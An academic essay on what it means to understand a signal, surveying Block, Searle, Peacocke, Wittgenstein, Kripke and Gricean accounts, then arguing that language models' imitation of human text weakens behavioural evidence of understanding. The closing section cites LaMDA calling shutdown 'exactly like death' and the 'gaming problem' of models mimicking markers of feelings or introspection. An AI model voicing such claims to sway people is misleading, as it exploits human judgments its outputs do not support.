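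Real people also misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them could combine a smaller tree with some tricks. Block illustrates such tricks with a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone mentioned their father, the program might return a question about what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

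The impossibility of the full machine considerably strengthens the evidential reading, though it doesn't save the constitutive one. If no list could hold the replies, anything that responds sensibly through a long and varied conversation must be doing more than looking them up, so good behaviour is evidence about the mechanism too. Such behaviour is weaker evidence against a mixture of stored text and tricks, which is why *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats sophisticated mimicry as the hypothesis to rule out and looks for evidence inside the models.

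Someone might also object that the machine can only hold a conversation of a fixed length. Block replied that people have a limit too, because they die and could not keep talking for five hundred years. The objector could answer that our command of language would let us continue forever if we had unlimited memory and never died or lost interest. Block was happy to accept this answer, because it requires separating the mechanism for language from memory and motivation, which means talking about what goes on inside the speaker.

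Block accepts that the conversation displays intelligence, but he thinks it is the programmers' intelligence, which the judge has mistaken for the machine's. For him, this mistake shows exactly what is wrong with a purely behavioural test. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he thinks its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is its own although the parents produced the child. But if the list machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun.

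He compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Using a method he got from a comic book, Jones plays each grandmaster's moves against the other, so the grandmasters are really playing each other.

The argument does not depend on the programmers, though. In a footnote, Block says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. In that case, nobody would have thought of the pun. In both cases, the machine counts as unintelligent because it does so little processing.

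The most practical reply is that we need a criterion for agents we might actually meet, and this machine isn't one of them. Block answers in part that if anything rules the machine out, it is physics, whereas a law about intelligence would belong to psychology. In a world with different physics and the same human psychology, the machine could exist and the supposed law would be false. This answer isn't very convincing against someone who offers the criterion as a guide to agents in this world. We can reasonably diagnose measles from the spots, even if something else would cause the same spots under different laws of physics.

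Block's better answer concerns an amendment that Daniel Dennett pressed on him, which defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This excludes the list, but only by setting a condition on what happens inside the agent, so Block says that anyone who adopts it has already accepted psychologism. He also thinks it is the wrong condition. Some version of his machine might meet it if exponential growth need only be put off for long enough, and human beings might fail it if such growth must never occur, since our own methods may only postpone it.

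### Searle's room

A year earlier, the philosopher John Searle had published a thought experiment that people often confuse with this one. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) was a response to programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, though the story doesn't say so. Supporters claimed that the program literally understood the story.

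Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch, then a third, along with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and passing certain symbols back out. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call his symbols answers. He becomes so good at this that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The argument is then:

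1. The man in the room follows the whole program and doesn't understand Chinese.
2. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that the man lacks.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
4. A person could carry out any other program in the same way, so no program is enough by itself.

This conclusion goes much further than Block's, because his argument leaves open that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems might be intelligent. Block says that some systems in which a person shuffles the symbols would be intelligent too. Searle claims that no purely formal principles would suffice for understanding, not merely that two machines can have the same inputs and outputs while working on different principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his main target is the theory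 that minds are information-processing systems. A functionalist such as Sekatskaya can dismiss the list machine because it lacks the right internal states, but has to answer Searle.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand a word of Chinese. If supporters say that a Chinese-speaking subsystem inside him understands, Searle replies that it knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle", whereas his English-speaking subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. Searle adds that by this reasoning a stomach might understand things, since we can describe it as processing information.

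The comparison with the stomach doesn't work against someone who relies on dispositions to act, because a stomach has no disposition to respond to a red flag by staying out of the sea. The man in the room lacks the right dispositions too, as William Robinson noted in a discussion of Harnad (2011), *Minds, Brains and Turing*. Suppose the people outside pass in a note in Chinese saying that he can have a hamburger whenever he likes by pressing the green button. Following the rules, he sends out a polite note of thanks, but he never presses the button, even as he gets hungrier. Robinson concludes that this alone shows he didn't understand the note. (Harnad replies that the man knows he doesn't understand because he lacks the feeling of understanding, which raises the separate matter of experience.) So on the behavioural criterion, as on Searle's view, the man himself doesn't understand Chinese.

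It disagrees with Searle about robots. The robot reply puts the computer in a body with a camera, arms and legs, so that it can see hamburgers and press buttons. Searle answers that he could take the computer's place inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives would come from the camera, and some he sends out would move the arms, but he wouldn't know this and would still understand only the rules. He concludes that the robot doesn't understand either.

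This answer seems weaker than his answer to the systems reply. When the man memorised everything, he was the whole system, but inside the robot he is only a component, and his ignorance is little evidence about the whole. No single brain cell needs to understand English for a person to understand it. Searle could have the man memorise the robot's program as well and let it control his own body. His hand would then press the green button when he was hungry, but if we asked him in English why, he couldn't tell us. One body would have two sets of dispositions that barely connect, and it would be unclear whether to count one agent or two.

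Searle concedes that if a robot behaved just like a human being, it would be rational, even irresistible, to think it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He says we would withdraw that judgement if we found a man inside following rules about meaningless symbols. When critics ask how he knows that other people understand, he answers that this is a different question from what he is attributing to them. He therefore accepts something like the evidential reading and rejects the constitutive one. He thinks understanding depends on causal powers that brains have and programs lack. He doesn't say what those powers are, and he allows that Martians made of different stuff might have them too.

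### The Martian puppet

Byrne's *Interpretivism* describes a 1983 example from Christopher Peacocke in which a computer on Mars operates a human body that has no brain. The Martians have given the computer a vast but finite number of conditionals, each specifying what a typical human being with a certain past would do in response to a certain stimulus. The body therefore behaves exactly as a person would, but Peacocke held that it has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette".

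Suppose the body is on the beach and turns back at the red flag. If a Martian were watching through the body's eyes and steering it live, this would show the Martian's understanding of the flag. The body would be like a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because someone at the other end hears the questions. Robinson's essay for the National Humanities Center, *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot*, makes the same point about someone who gets detailed instructions by phone about what to say and do, and whose actions therefore show the caller's intelligence.

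But in Peacocke's version the Martians have gone home. They never see this flag, and they may never have thought about this beach. Nobody understands the flag on this occasion, unless the body and its computer together understand it. At most, the Martians once understood a description of a similar situation and wrote down what a person would do in it.

Robinson recommends that whatever enables a robot to act appropriately should be inside it. This excludes the caller on the phone, but location can't be what matters. Byrne points out that we could shrink the Martian computer to the size of a brain and put it in the skull, and thinks this shouldn't change our opinion of the body's mental life. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar starts a similar story with the opposite change, moving a person's living brain to a vat and connecting it to the body by radio. A swimmer in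 that condition who turned back at the flag would presumably understand it as well as before. Her brain is hers wherever it is because it learned from her past and pursues her aims, whereas the caller has a life and aims of their own.

Byrne calls Peacocke's verdict on the puppet debatable, and the verdict does seem to depend partly on the Martians. The word "marionette" suggests that somebody is pulling strings. If we remove the puppeteers and the distance, we are left with a body that runs on a list, as in Block's example, and the only remaining objection is to its use of the list.

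### The table and the formula

The table of measured falls in the example from Chen and colleagues is a list small enough to exist. The program that uses it, LOOK-UP, outscored EQUATION, which uses the formula d = ½gt² from Newton's laws. Here d is the distance fallen, t is the time, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For a two-second fall, the formula gives ½ × 9.8 × 4, or 19.6 metres. A real ball falls slightly less far because of air resistance. LOOK-UP has a measurement of a real two-second fall, so its answer can be more accurate.

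Given a time of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no entry and fails. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has a similar example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so can't give the answer to 13 × 12. Chen and colleagues point out that someone who thinks understanding consists in ability can therefore still prefer EQUATION, by testing both programs on times that are not in LOOK-UP's table. Even on an ability-based view, Dr Benchmark was wrong to rely on the test score, because it measured only a small part of the ability.

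Such tests don't settle the deeper disagreement, because we can extend the table. A table with a measurement for every hundredth of a second up to ten seconds needs only a thousand entries, and with it LOOK-UP will answer every question in that range at least as well as EQUATION. Dr Benchmark can then say that LOOK-UP understands falls of up to ten seconds at least as well as EQUATION does, and Dr Decode can say that LOOK-UP still understands nothing. They would agree about every answer the programs give or would give in that range, and disagree only about whether giving those answers is understanding or a sign of it.

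They could also disagree about what the programs are supposed to understand. Chen and colleagues suggest that if LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, its connection with actual falling objects might justify crediting it with some narrow understanding of them, though hardly of gravity. EQUATION is a better candidate for understanding gravity. To make it predict falls on the Moon, we change g to 1.6, and every answer changes. The fall in two seconds, for example, becomes 3.2 metres. Adapting LOOK-UP in the same way would take a thousand new measurements.

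Nobody could store Block's list of every hour-long conversation, but as the example shows, anyone can store a thousand distances, or what to do at each of twenty warning signs. In a small enough domain, perfect responses are therefore poor evidence that the agent is doing more than retrieving them. We learn more by asking about unfamiliar cases, such as gravity on the Moon, a damaged sign, or a lifeguard who announces that the danger flag is now purple.

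### What the mechanism has to do

These cases suggest that a defender of the behavioural criterion could also require that the agent's own processing produce its responses, using internal states that the agent reuses wherever the same information is relevant.

The words "the agent's own" exclude the caller on the phone, the Martian at the controls and the grandmasters whose moves Jones copies. The reuse condition excludes the lists, including one that arose by accident. In Block's machine, changing one stored reply about red flags affects only the conversations that reach that reply. If the cautious swimmer changed her mind about what red flags mean, that would affect whether she swims, what she shouts to her children and what she tells the tourist. A simple ban on lists would be weaker, since programmers could evade it by storing the list in encoded form and decoding each entry as needed.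 The reuse condition still excludes that machine, because changing the decoder would garble its replies on every subject, and no part of the decoder deals with red flags in particular.

An agent can meet the condition by relying on memory, as long as the memory then guides everything it should. Most people learn the meaning of a red flag by rote, for example. A child may also know by heart that 12 × 12 is 144, but if she then adds 12 to get 13 × 12, she is using the stored answer to work out a new one, which a bare table doesn't do.

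The condition doesn't require a brain or any particular kind of program either, and it doesn't satisfy Searle. The man in his room might follow a program with many reusable states. The man fails the behavioural criterion because he never presses the button, but a robot running such a program could meet both the criterion and the condition. Someone who agrees with Searle that this robot understands nothing needs a much stronger requirement. The condition also allows a machine that predicts what you would do by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. Block thinks this machine is arguably unintelligent, but he admits that his case against it is incomplete, and it is not obvious that such a detailed simulation would lack understanding.

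A defender of the criterion can refuse to add a requirement about mechanism. Pelczar argues that a system's cognitive properties depend only on how its outputs depend on its inputs, whatever the wiring in between. In his example, a brainless body has a computer that searches an enormous set of spreadsheets, and on a view like his the spreadsheets sustain a mind as well as a brain would. This view is consistent and keeps the criterion simple, but it means accepting that the robot in the crane understands "Stop the crane!" even if it does nothing more than search for a matching row.

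Adding the condition seems better, though it means abandoning the constitutive reading as originally stated, because two agents could now have exactly the same dispositions while only one of them understood. Block would be right to call that a concession. The condition also moves the criterion closer to accounts on which understanding consists in having an internal model, though it doesn't require that the reusable states be accurate or resemble what they are about. Still, it makes the criterion a more complete way of telling who understands a signal. We still need the dispositions to distinguish the cautious swimmer from the tourist, and we rarely need to examine the internal states of either, because neither could store the list.

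## What an inner grasp might be

The philosopher Galen Strawson imagines Jack, who speaks only English, and Jacques, who speaks only French, listening to the same news bulletin in French. The same sounds reach both men, but only Jacques follows the news. Strawson concludes that the two men have different experiences, and that Jack lacks the experience of understanding.

Jack also lacks the right dispositions. If the newsreader warned of a gas leak in their street, only Jacques would leave the house. But suppose a robot left too, and its own reusable internal states produced the response. Many people would still say that it lacked something Jacques has. The missing thing might be an experience, knowledge of what the newsreader meant, or whatever makes one response to her words correct and another mistaken. (It might also be an internal model, though whether a system has one is largely a matter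 for experiment.)

### The experience of understanding

Strawson (2011), in *Cognitive phenomenology*, holds that conscious experience is cognitive as well as sensory. Sceptics can agree that Jacques's experience differs from Jack's but say that the difference is entirely sensory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology*, they point out that inner speech and an image of Paris may accompany the thought that Paris is a beautiful city. On their view, we notice how the speech and the image feel, and the thought itself has no feel.

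There is an even simpler explanation for speech. Nes (2016), in *On What We Experience When We Hear People Speak*, discusses Casey O'Callaghan's suggestion that people who learn a language learn to hear its particular sounds. Jacques may hear where each French word ends, while Jack hears something closer to a continuous noise. Chudnoff, in *Phenomenal Contrast Arguments for Cognitive Phenomenology*, agrees with Strawson that some experiences of thinking are more than sensory, but doesn't think an argument is very strong if it relies only on a contrast like this one.

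Examples that keep the sights and sounds fixed are more convincing. In one of Chudnoff's, you read "If a < 1, then 2 − 2a > 0" and wonder whether it is true. Then you see that if a is less than 1, 2a must be less than 2, so 2 − 2a must be positive. The symbols on the page look the same as before. Nes compares two people who hear Italian speech with an English translation alongside. Both know what the speaker is saying, but only one relies on the translation, and Nes suggests that they may still experience the Italian differently.

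Even if there is such an experience, it could be only an effect of understanding. Nes calls this kind of view "conservative", meaning that grasping the meaning of speech may cause changes in what it is like to hear it but isn't part of that experience. To show that Jacques's understanding consists in his experience, Strawson's supporters would have to show that he couldn't have one without the other.

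### Being able to go on

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* that people can have the same picture in mind when they hear a word and still use the word differently. Suppose you hear the word "cube" and a drawing of a cube comes to mind. The drawing suggests one use of the word, but you could also point to a triangular prism, call it a cube, and find a method of projection that makes the drawing fit. You might picture the right method of projection too, perhaps as lines joining two cubes, but people could also apply that picture in different ways. Similarly, two swimmers might both picture a drowning man whenever they see a red flag, though one takes the flag as a warning and the other as a notice that a lifesaving class is about to start.

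His best-known example of sudden understanding is a number series. A writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and B watches until he can say "Now I can go on!" Several things might have happened:

- B tried various formulas and found that n² + n − 1 gives all the numbers so far.
- He noticed that the differences between the numbers are 4, 6, 8 and 10.
- He recognised the series.
- He said nothing and simply continued it, perhaps with a feeling that it was easy.

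In each case B can write 41 next, so understanding the series doesn't require any one of these experiences. None of them is sufficient either, because the formula could occur to someone who had no idea what to do with it. Wittgenstein added that even if we found something that happened in every case, we would still need a reason to think it was the understanding.

He thought that the circumstances justify B in saying "Now I can go on", for example that B has learnt algebra and used formulas like this before. He compared the remark to a signal, and said that we judge whether B used it rightly by what B does next. He also noticed that understanding doesn't last in the way experiences do. A person can be in continuous pain from yesterday until today, and we can ask when it eased, but it would be odd to say that she has "continuously" understood a word since yesterday, or to ask whether her understanding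 eased overnight.

This seems a good argument against identifying understanding with any passing experience, but Wittgenstein only partly supports the behavioural criterion. He called the way someone applies a rule a criterion of understanding it, but he denied that we can say how far a pupil must continue a series before he has mastered it. He also saw a problem with calling knowledge a disposition if that means a state of some mental apparatus, because we should then be able to identify the state from how the apparatus is built as well as from what it does. The condition about reusable internal states is an attempt to provide something of that kind.

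The argument also does not rule out a weaker requirement of experience. In *Mental Reality*, Strawson defines a mental being as one capable of experience and holds that only mental beings have mental properties. A person in dreamless sleep is still a mental being, and an act of understanding need not come with any particular experience. If understanding is a mental property, then on this view a machine incapable of experience understands nothing, however well it responds. Strawson acknowledges that this is an intuition rather than an argument.

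Strawson's own examples show how hard his definition is to apply. One is a machine that sorts circles from squares using a round hole and a square hole, sized so that each shape falls only through its own. Hardly anyone would say it has a mind. Another is a creature that can hear and smell but has no visual experience. It sorts the shapes by blindsight, responding to the light from them without consciously seeing anything. Strawson thinks that opinions may differ on whether this is a mental ability, and that the question doesn't matter much. But suppose the creature also responded to red flags in all the ways the cautious swimmer does. On Strawson's definition it could understand them, but an otherwise similar creature that couldn't hear or smell could not. It is hard to see why hearing or smell should make that difference.

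### Working out a confusing sentence

The British philosopher Michael Dummett read Wittgenstein as holding that if you know a language, you need only hear a sentence in it to understand it. Dummett objected that a sentence can baffle us at first and become clear when we think about it. Longworth (2009), in *A Plea for Understanding*, gives the example "He is too intelligent to expect us to beat." Most people can't make sense of this when they hear it. It means that he is too intelligent for anyone to expect us to beat him. They knew the words and the grammar all along, so something must have happened when the sentence became clear.

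Longworth (2010), in *Some Models of Linguistic Understanding*, distinguishes the ability to understand, the achievement of using it successfully, and the state that results. Each can concern either what a sentence means or what a speaker says with it. If a woman called Florence says the sentence about the world chess champion, the possibilities are:

| | Ability | Achievement | State |
|---|---|---|---|
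| What the sentence means | Knowing the words and constructions | Working out that someone is too intelligent for anyone to expect "us" to beat him | Understanding the sentence |
| What the speaker said | Being able to tell whom people are talking about | Realising that Florence means the champion | Understanding Florence |

Longworth doesn't think Dummett's objection is quite decisive. Wittgenstein's defenders can admit that something changes in the listener's mind, as long as the change isn't an awareness of what the sentence expresses. The listener might just start to hear the words grouped differently. Longworth also quotes Gottlob Frege, who thought that when we use a word like "integral" we are rarely conscious of everything that belongs to its sense. Usually we have in mind only the word and a dim knowledge that we could recall the sense if we wanted to.

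The behavioural criterion can allow for Dummett's event if we specify times. Before the sentence becomes clear, Florence's listener can't use it to decide whether to bet on her own team. Afterwards she can, and she decides not to bet. The achievement is acquiring the disposition to act on the sentence, and the ability is a standing tendency to acquire such dispositions. If the crane operator needs five seconds to untangle an order, he understands English throughout those five seconds, but he understands the order only at the end.

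A feeling of sudden clarity may mark that moment, but the feeling can mislead. In another of Wittgenstein's examples, a man trying to remember a tune says "Now I know it", starts singing, and gets stuck.

### Recovering what the speaker meant

Someone can understand a sentence without understanding the person who uses it. Peet, in *Understanding, Luck, and Communicative Value*, imagines coming home to a note that reads "Jeg er ikke her" ("I am not here"). A reader who knows the language understands the sentence but not the message, because he doesn't know who wrote it. Someone can also understand a speaker while misreading her sentence. A man with a splinter in his eye asks his sister, a medical professional, whether to get treatment, and she replies, "No eye injury is too small to be ignored." Strictly, her sentence means that people can ignore any eye injury, however small, but neither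 of them notices, and he understands what she means.

Philosophers in the tradition of Paul Grice conclude that a hearer must recognise what the speaker is trying to get across. Hyska (2023), in *Luck and the Value of Communication*, states their view as three conditions. The signal must lead the hearer to adopt an attitude, such as belief, towards some content. The content must fit what the speaker intended to convey. It must be evident to the hearer that the speaker intended this.

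A hearer can react correctly without understanding what the speaker meant. Suppose a foreman points towards a crane and shouts, "That cable's frayed!" He means the hoist cable, which is holding up the load, but the operator thinks he means the power cable and shuts everything down. The operator stops, as the foreman wanted, but is mistaken about which cable the foreman meant.

This is a problem for anyone who judges understanding by a single reaction, but less so for the behavioural criterion, because the operator's mistake affects what else he is disposed to do. He would call an electrician to look at the power cable, and might let a workmate walk under the load.

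Other cases are harder to detect in this way. Peet discusses one from Brian Loar, in which Smith and Jones have been talking about a man they see on the train every morning. A man is being interviewed on television, and Smith says, "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on the screen. Jones thinks Smith means the man on the train. The two are the same man, but neither Smith nor Jones knows this. Jones has the right person in mind by luck, and he seems not to have understood Smith. But even here his dispositions show that he hasn't understood, since he couldn't say what the man on television does for a living.

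Dispositions help less in a case that Peet takes from Alex Byrne and Michael Thau. Tony thinks of a hospital patient as the amnesiac in room 101 and privately names him "Winston". Alex doesn't know that Tony has seen the patient, but happens to invent the same name and to think of him in the same way. When Alex says "Winston will never recover", Tony forms exactly the belief that Alex wanted to convey. He is disposed to act on the remark just as a colleague who had learnt the name from Alex would be. If Tony still fails to understand the remark, it is only because his belief matches Alex's by coincidence.

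Peet initially takes such cases to suggest that understanding requires a "safe" judgement about what the speaker said, meaning that the hearer couldn't easily have been wrong when judging in the same way. Another reason to think that understanding is usually safe is that we gain knowledge about the world from what people tell us, and we could hardly do so if we got their messages right only by luck.

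But Peet also gives counterexamples. In one, from Dean Pettit, a visitor to Germany asks an old man what "Krankenschwester" means. The man correctly replies, "It means nurse", but he speaks no English and says the same thing to every tourist, whatever they ask. The visitor then uses the word correctly and can follow others when they use it. The visitor seems to understand the word, although he would have learnt the wrong meaning if the old man had picked up a different phrase.

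The behavioural criterion is right about the visitor, but it is unclear how much it matters that it ignores the luck in Tony's case. Hyska assumes that signals are valuable because they spread information, and asks what each condition adds to that value. If the right content has already reached the receiver, recognising the speaker's intention can't make its arrival more likely. Hyska argues that recognising the intention is still valuable as a kind of respect for the goal of passing on information, but that ruling out luck has no similar value. Ruling out luck may therefore matter more to whether Tony knows what Alex said than to whether Tony understands the signal.

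Requiring everyone to recognise intentions would also exclude too many cases of understanding. Peet, following Longworth, notes that young children understand speech, though they may not have the concept of saying something. A vervet monkey that responds properly to an alarm call probably doesn't think about what the caller intended. But sometimes a receiver can't respond appropriately without considering the sender's intentions. If a lifeguard points to huge waves and says "Lovely day for a swim", a person who misses the sarcasm may go in. The criterion already counts that person as misunderstanding, so it doesn't need a separate clause about intentions.

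Knowing what someone said isn't sufficient for understanding them either. Longworth objects that simply equating the two fails to distinguish understanding from other ways of knowing. Someone who relies on a translation of Italian speech knows what the speaker said, but she can't follow the Italian, and she can't keep responding appropriately if the translation stops.

### Plus and quus

Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learnt to write the even numbers and has passed every test up to 1000. When his teacher tells him to continue, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012 and insists that he is going on in the same way. It is as if he thought the order meant adding 2 until he reached 1000, then 4 until he reached 2000, with the step growing by 2 after every further thousand.

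In a 1982 book about Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke turned this into a general argument about meaning. Suppose that a woman has never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks her for 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which works like this:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

20 quus 30 is 50 and 56 quus 56 is 112, just as with plus, but 68 quus 57 is 5, while 68 plus 57 is 125. All her past answers fit both functions. The sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125 the right answer, given what she meant by "plus" before.

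Kripke had three objections to the obvious reply that she was disposed to say 125 all along. First, her dispositions are finite, whereas addition covers every pair of numbers. If we raise the threshold in the definition of quus from 57 to a number with ten billion digits, which would take over 300 years to read at one digit a second, her dispositions fit both functions equally well. Second, she is disposed to make mistakes, as Saul was when he forgot to carry. If people mean whatever function matches their dispositions, none of their answers can be mistaken. Third, the meaning of "plus" is supposed to determine what she should say, and a disposition determines only what she will say.

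These objections don't favour an inner grasp. If the formula n² + n − 1 comes into B's mind, the sceptic can ask what B means by the plus sign in it. A distinctive feeling of addition wouldn't rule out 5 any more than the drawing of a cube ruled out the prism. Kripke read Wittgenstein as concluding that no fact about an individual settles what she means, and that we are entitled to say she means plus when her answers agree with what the rest of us expect.

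Båve, in *Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions*, thinks that Kripke attacked an unnecessarily demanding version of the dispositional view. People can understand the word "prime" without being able to tell whether each number is prime, and poor adders can understand "plus". Båve looks for dispositions that are much easier to have, and works out an account for the concept AND. Slightly simplified, someone has this concept if and only if she has a concept c for which the following holds sufficiently often over a long enough period, for any propositions p and q:

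- If she considered inferring p (or q) from "p c q" for a suitable time, and had no motivating reason against doing so, she would immediately infer it.
- If she considered inferring "p c q" from p and q for a suitable time, and had no motivating reason against doing so, she would immediately infer it.

A motivating reason is a reason that moves a person, whether or not it is a good one. The clause about motivating reasons therefore has much the same effect as the "unless" clause in the behavioural criterion. It covers a logician whose strange theory leads him to reject the inference, and it would cover Besson's ice-cream buyer if we gave a similar account of "if".

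Båve handles error by choosing inferences so simple that people who consider them get them wrong only when something malfunctions in the brain, and the phrase "sufficiently often" allows for a few malfunctions. Because people are finite, nobody makes an inference whose premises are too long to think, but this doesn't matter because nobody can consider such an inference either.

Båve suggests a counting rule for "plus". When there are m things of one kind and n of another, and nothing is of both kinds, the rule is to infer that there are m + n things of one kind or the other. If 68 people are in the sea and 57 are on the sand, a woman who follows the rule infers that there are 68 + 57 people in the sea or on the sand. If she meant quus, she would be saying that there were five, although there were 125. The rule therefore favours plus over quus even if she never works out the sum.

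This seems a good reply to the objection about error, but only a partial one to the objection about finitude. The account still implies that she would make the right inference about enormous numbers if she could think about them, and a sceptic will ask what makes that true of her now. It also relies on the mental events of considering and inferring. Båve says that the account avoids exceptions partly because so little can intervene between these events, whereas a great deal can intervene between hearing a signal and acting on it. The account therefore supports a behavioural criterion that counts inferences as responses more than it supports one that counts only outward behaviour.

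Båve sets aside the objection that dispositions can't determine what the woman should answer, saying that other philosophers have rebutted it. The signalling game suggests a separate reply. The newcomer to Boston who has the lantern code backwards is wrong by the standard of the people hanging the lanterns, whatever he is disposed to do. Likewise, someone applying the criterion can take the content of "plus" from the established practice and check whether the woman's dispositions fit it. The sceptic can then ask what fixes the content of the whole practice, which has also involved only finitely many sums. But every theory of meaning faces this problem, including those that appeal to an inner grasp.

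### Who could tell?

Each candidate would add a different clause to the behavioural criterion:

| Candidate | The agent must also... | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | have an experience of understanding, or at least be capable of experience | The agent, perhaps; others only by inference |
| Knowledge | recover what the sender meant, and not by luck | Others, by asking questions and finding out how the agent arrived at its answer |
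| Correctness | meet a standard that its own dispositions don't set | Others who know the practice |

"Inner grasp" is a misleading name for knowledge and correctness, because the agent often can't easily tell whether it has them. Tony doesn't know that the match with Alex is a coincidence, and the newcomer to Boston feels sure he knows the code. In both cases, an outsider who knew a little more could see the problem.

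Experience is different, because tests of behaviour can't show that it is missing. Imagine a being with all of Jacques's dispositions but no experiences. If we asked whether it was following the news, it would say yes, just as he does, and it would respond to any further test as he would.

If understanding requires experience, then it requires consciousness. We then couldn't say that a language model understood "Stop the crane!" until we knew it was conscious, however well it responded to the order. The requirements of knowledge and correctness don't have this consequence on their own, because a system could reliably work out what people meant and conform to their practices whether or not it had any experiences.

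Some philosophers would deny this because they hold that all aboutness derives from consciousness. On their view, a system that had never been conscious might have no thoughts of its own to match what the speaker meant, so requiring knowledge would mean requiring consciousness too. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone can believe in a distinctive experience of thinking without accepting this theory. Strawson's example of Jack and Jacques is therefore not enough to establish the theory.

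Understanding may not require the same thing for every signal. In *On Travelling Concepts*, Stokhof (2025) defends a pluralist view of concepts and applies it to understanding in generative AI. Pluralism has some appeal here because understanding sarcasm requires working out what the speaker intends, while understanding a red flag usually doesn't. Anyone who thinks understanding always requires consciousness needs an argument that applies to understanding red flags as well as grief.

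## Why imitation weakens the evidence

If a seven-year-old tells us that a red flag on a beach means nobody should swim, we usually conclude that she understands it. A language model will say the same thing, perhaps more fluently. But the model learned by predicting text that people wrote, and people have written a great deal about red flags. It might well give the right answer whether or not it understands. Put generally:

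1. People who understand a signal normally respond to it in certain ways, and we treat those responses as signs of understanding.
2. A system trained to reproduce what people say will give the same responses whether or not it has what normally produces them in people.
3. Responses that a system would give either way can't help us tell whether it understands.
4. So in such a system, these responses are not evidence of understanding.

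Suppose a child who understands the flag has a 90% chance of explaining it correctly, and a child who doesn't has a 5% chance. A correct explanation then multiplies the odds that she understands by 90/5, or 18. If we started at 50% confidence, we should now be about 95% confident. Now suppose a model that understands the flag also has a 90% chance, but one that doesn't has an 80% chance. A correct explanation then multiplies the odds by only 90/80, which raises our confidence from 50% to about 53%. Premise 2 as stated makes the two chances equal, so a correct explanation would be no evidence of understanding. That is probably too strong, but imitation can still remove most of the explanation's value as evidence.

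### Butterflies and state capitals

Monarch butterflies are toxic, and predators avoid anything with their colours. Viceroy butterflies evolved to look like them. *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2026) uses cases like this to define mimicry. A receiver, here the predator, treats a visible feature of the original as a sign of a hidden feature. The mimic has a similar visible feature because of how receivers react to the resemblance. A viceroy might also be toxic, but it is still a mimic if its resemblance to the monarch explains its colours better than its own toxicity does.

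They then argue that in cases of mimicry, we can't normally infer the hidden feature from the visible one alone. Many AI systems mimic the outward signs of consciousness, so we can't infer from those signs that the systems are conscious. They might still be conscious, just as the viceroy might be toxic, but anyone who claims they are conscious needs a further argument.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to a child who learns words by copying adults. If you say "blicket" while holding a blicket and she repeats it, she is imitating you, but she says it because she has grasped what the thing is called. The reasoning also doesn't apply to an alien who steps out of a spaceship and greets us, since nobody designed the alien to resemble us. Schwitzgebel and Pober think we should presume that such an alien is conscious, but that we shouldn't presume the same of a robot designed to mimic people, even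 if it greets us equally well.

One of Schwitzgebel and Pober's examples concerns knowledge, which is closer to understanding. A language model outputs "Sacramento" when asked for the capital of California. It would output something else if people had written something else, even if Sacramento were still the capital, and it would still output "Sacramento" if the capital had moved but the texts had stayed the same. They conclude that the answer doesn't show that the model knows the capital, because the first stage of its training rewards only similarity to human text.

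Dependence on text doesn't seem to disqualify the model from knowing things. A schoolgirl in Norway who learned the capital from an atlas would also be wrong if the atlas were wrong, and she still knows the capital. A better reason for doubt is that her teachers wanted her to get the answer right and to use it elsewhere, for instance to find the city on a map, whereas training a model to predict text rewards only the wording.

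Schwitzgebel and Pober note that later training can reward a model for correct answers and for achieving goals, so current models are not pure mimics. They still consider mimicry the main reason the models' outputs resemble ours. Even if mimicry explains a model's English, it may not explain everything the model does in English. If later training rewarded a model for repairing programs so that they ran, imitation may explain why it describes a repair fluently, but it doesn't fully explain why the repair works.

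### The gaming problem

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA had feelings. Its replies to him had included the claim that being turned off would be "exactly like death". In their essay *What has feelings?* (reproduced by York University's news site YFile, 2023), the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call the case an instance of the "gaming problem", in which a system without feelings can use human-generated training data to mimic the behaviour that persuades people that something has feelings. When this happens, the behaviour is no longer evidence of feelings, even if the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

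Andrews and Birch contrast this with research on animals. Scientists look for markers of pain, such as nursing a wound or giving up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus once it becomes severe enough. An octopus has not learned which behaviors scientists count as markers, so if it shows many of them, the best explanation is that it feels pain. A robot built at Imperial College London to train doctors makes pained faces when someone presses on it. It only has to register the pressure and produce the face a typical person would make, so its expressions are no evidence of pain.

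The problem extends to stock questions, such as what a red flag means, and to anything a model says about its own understanding. People often write "Yes, I see what you mean," so a model that writes it could be imitating them. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) reports a remark by the researcher Lindsey that models have a playbook for acting like introspective agents, whether or not they are introspective.

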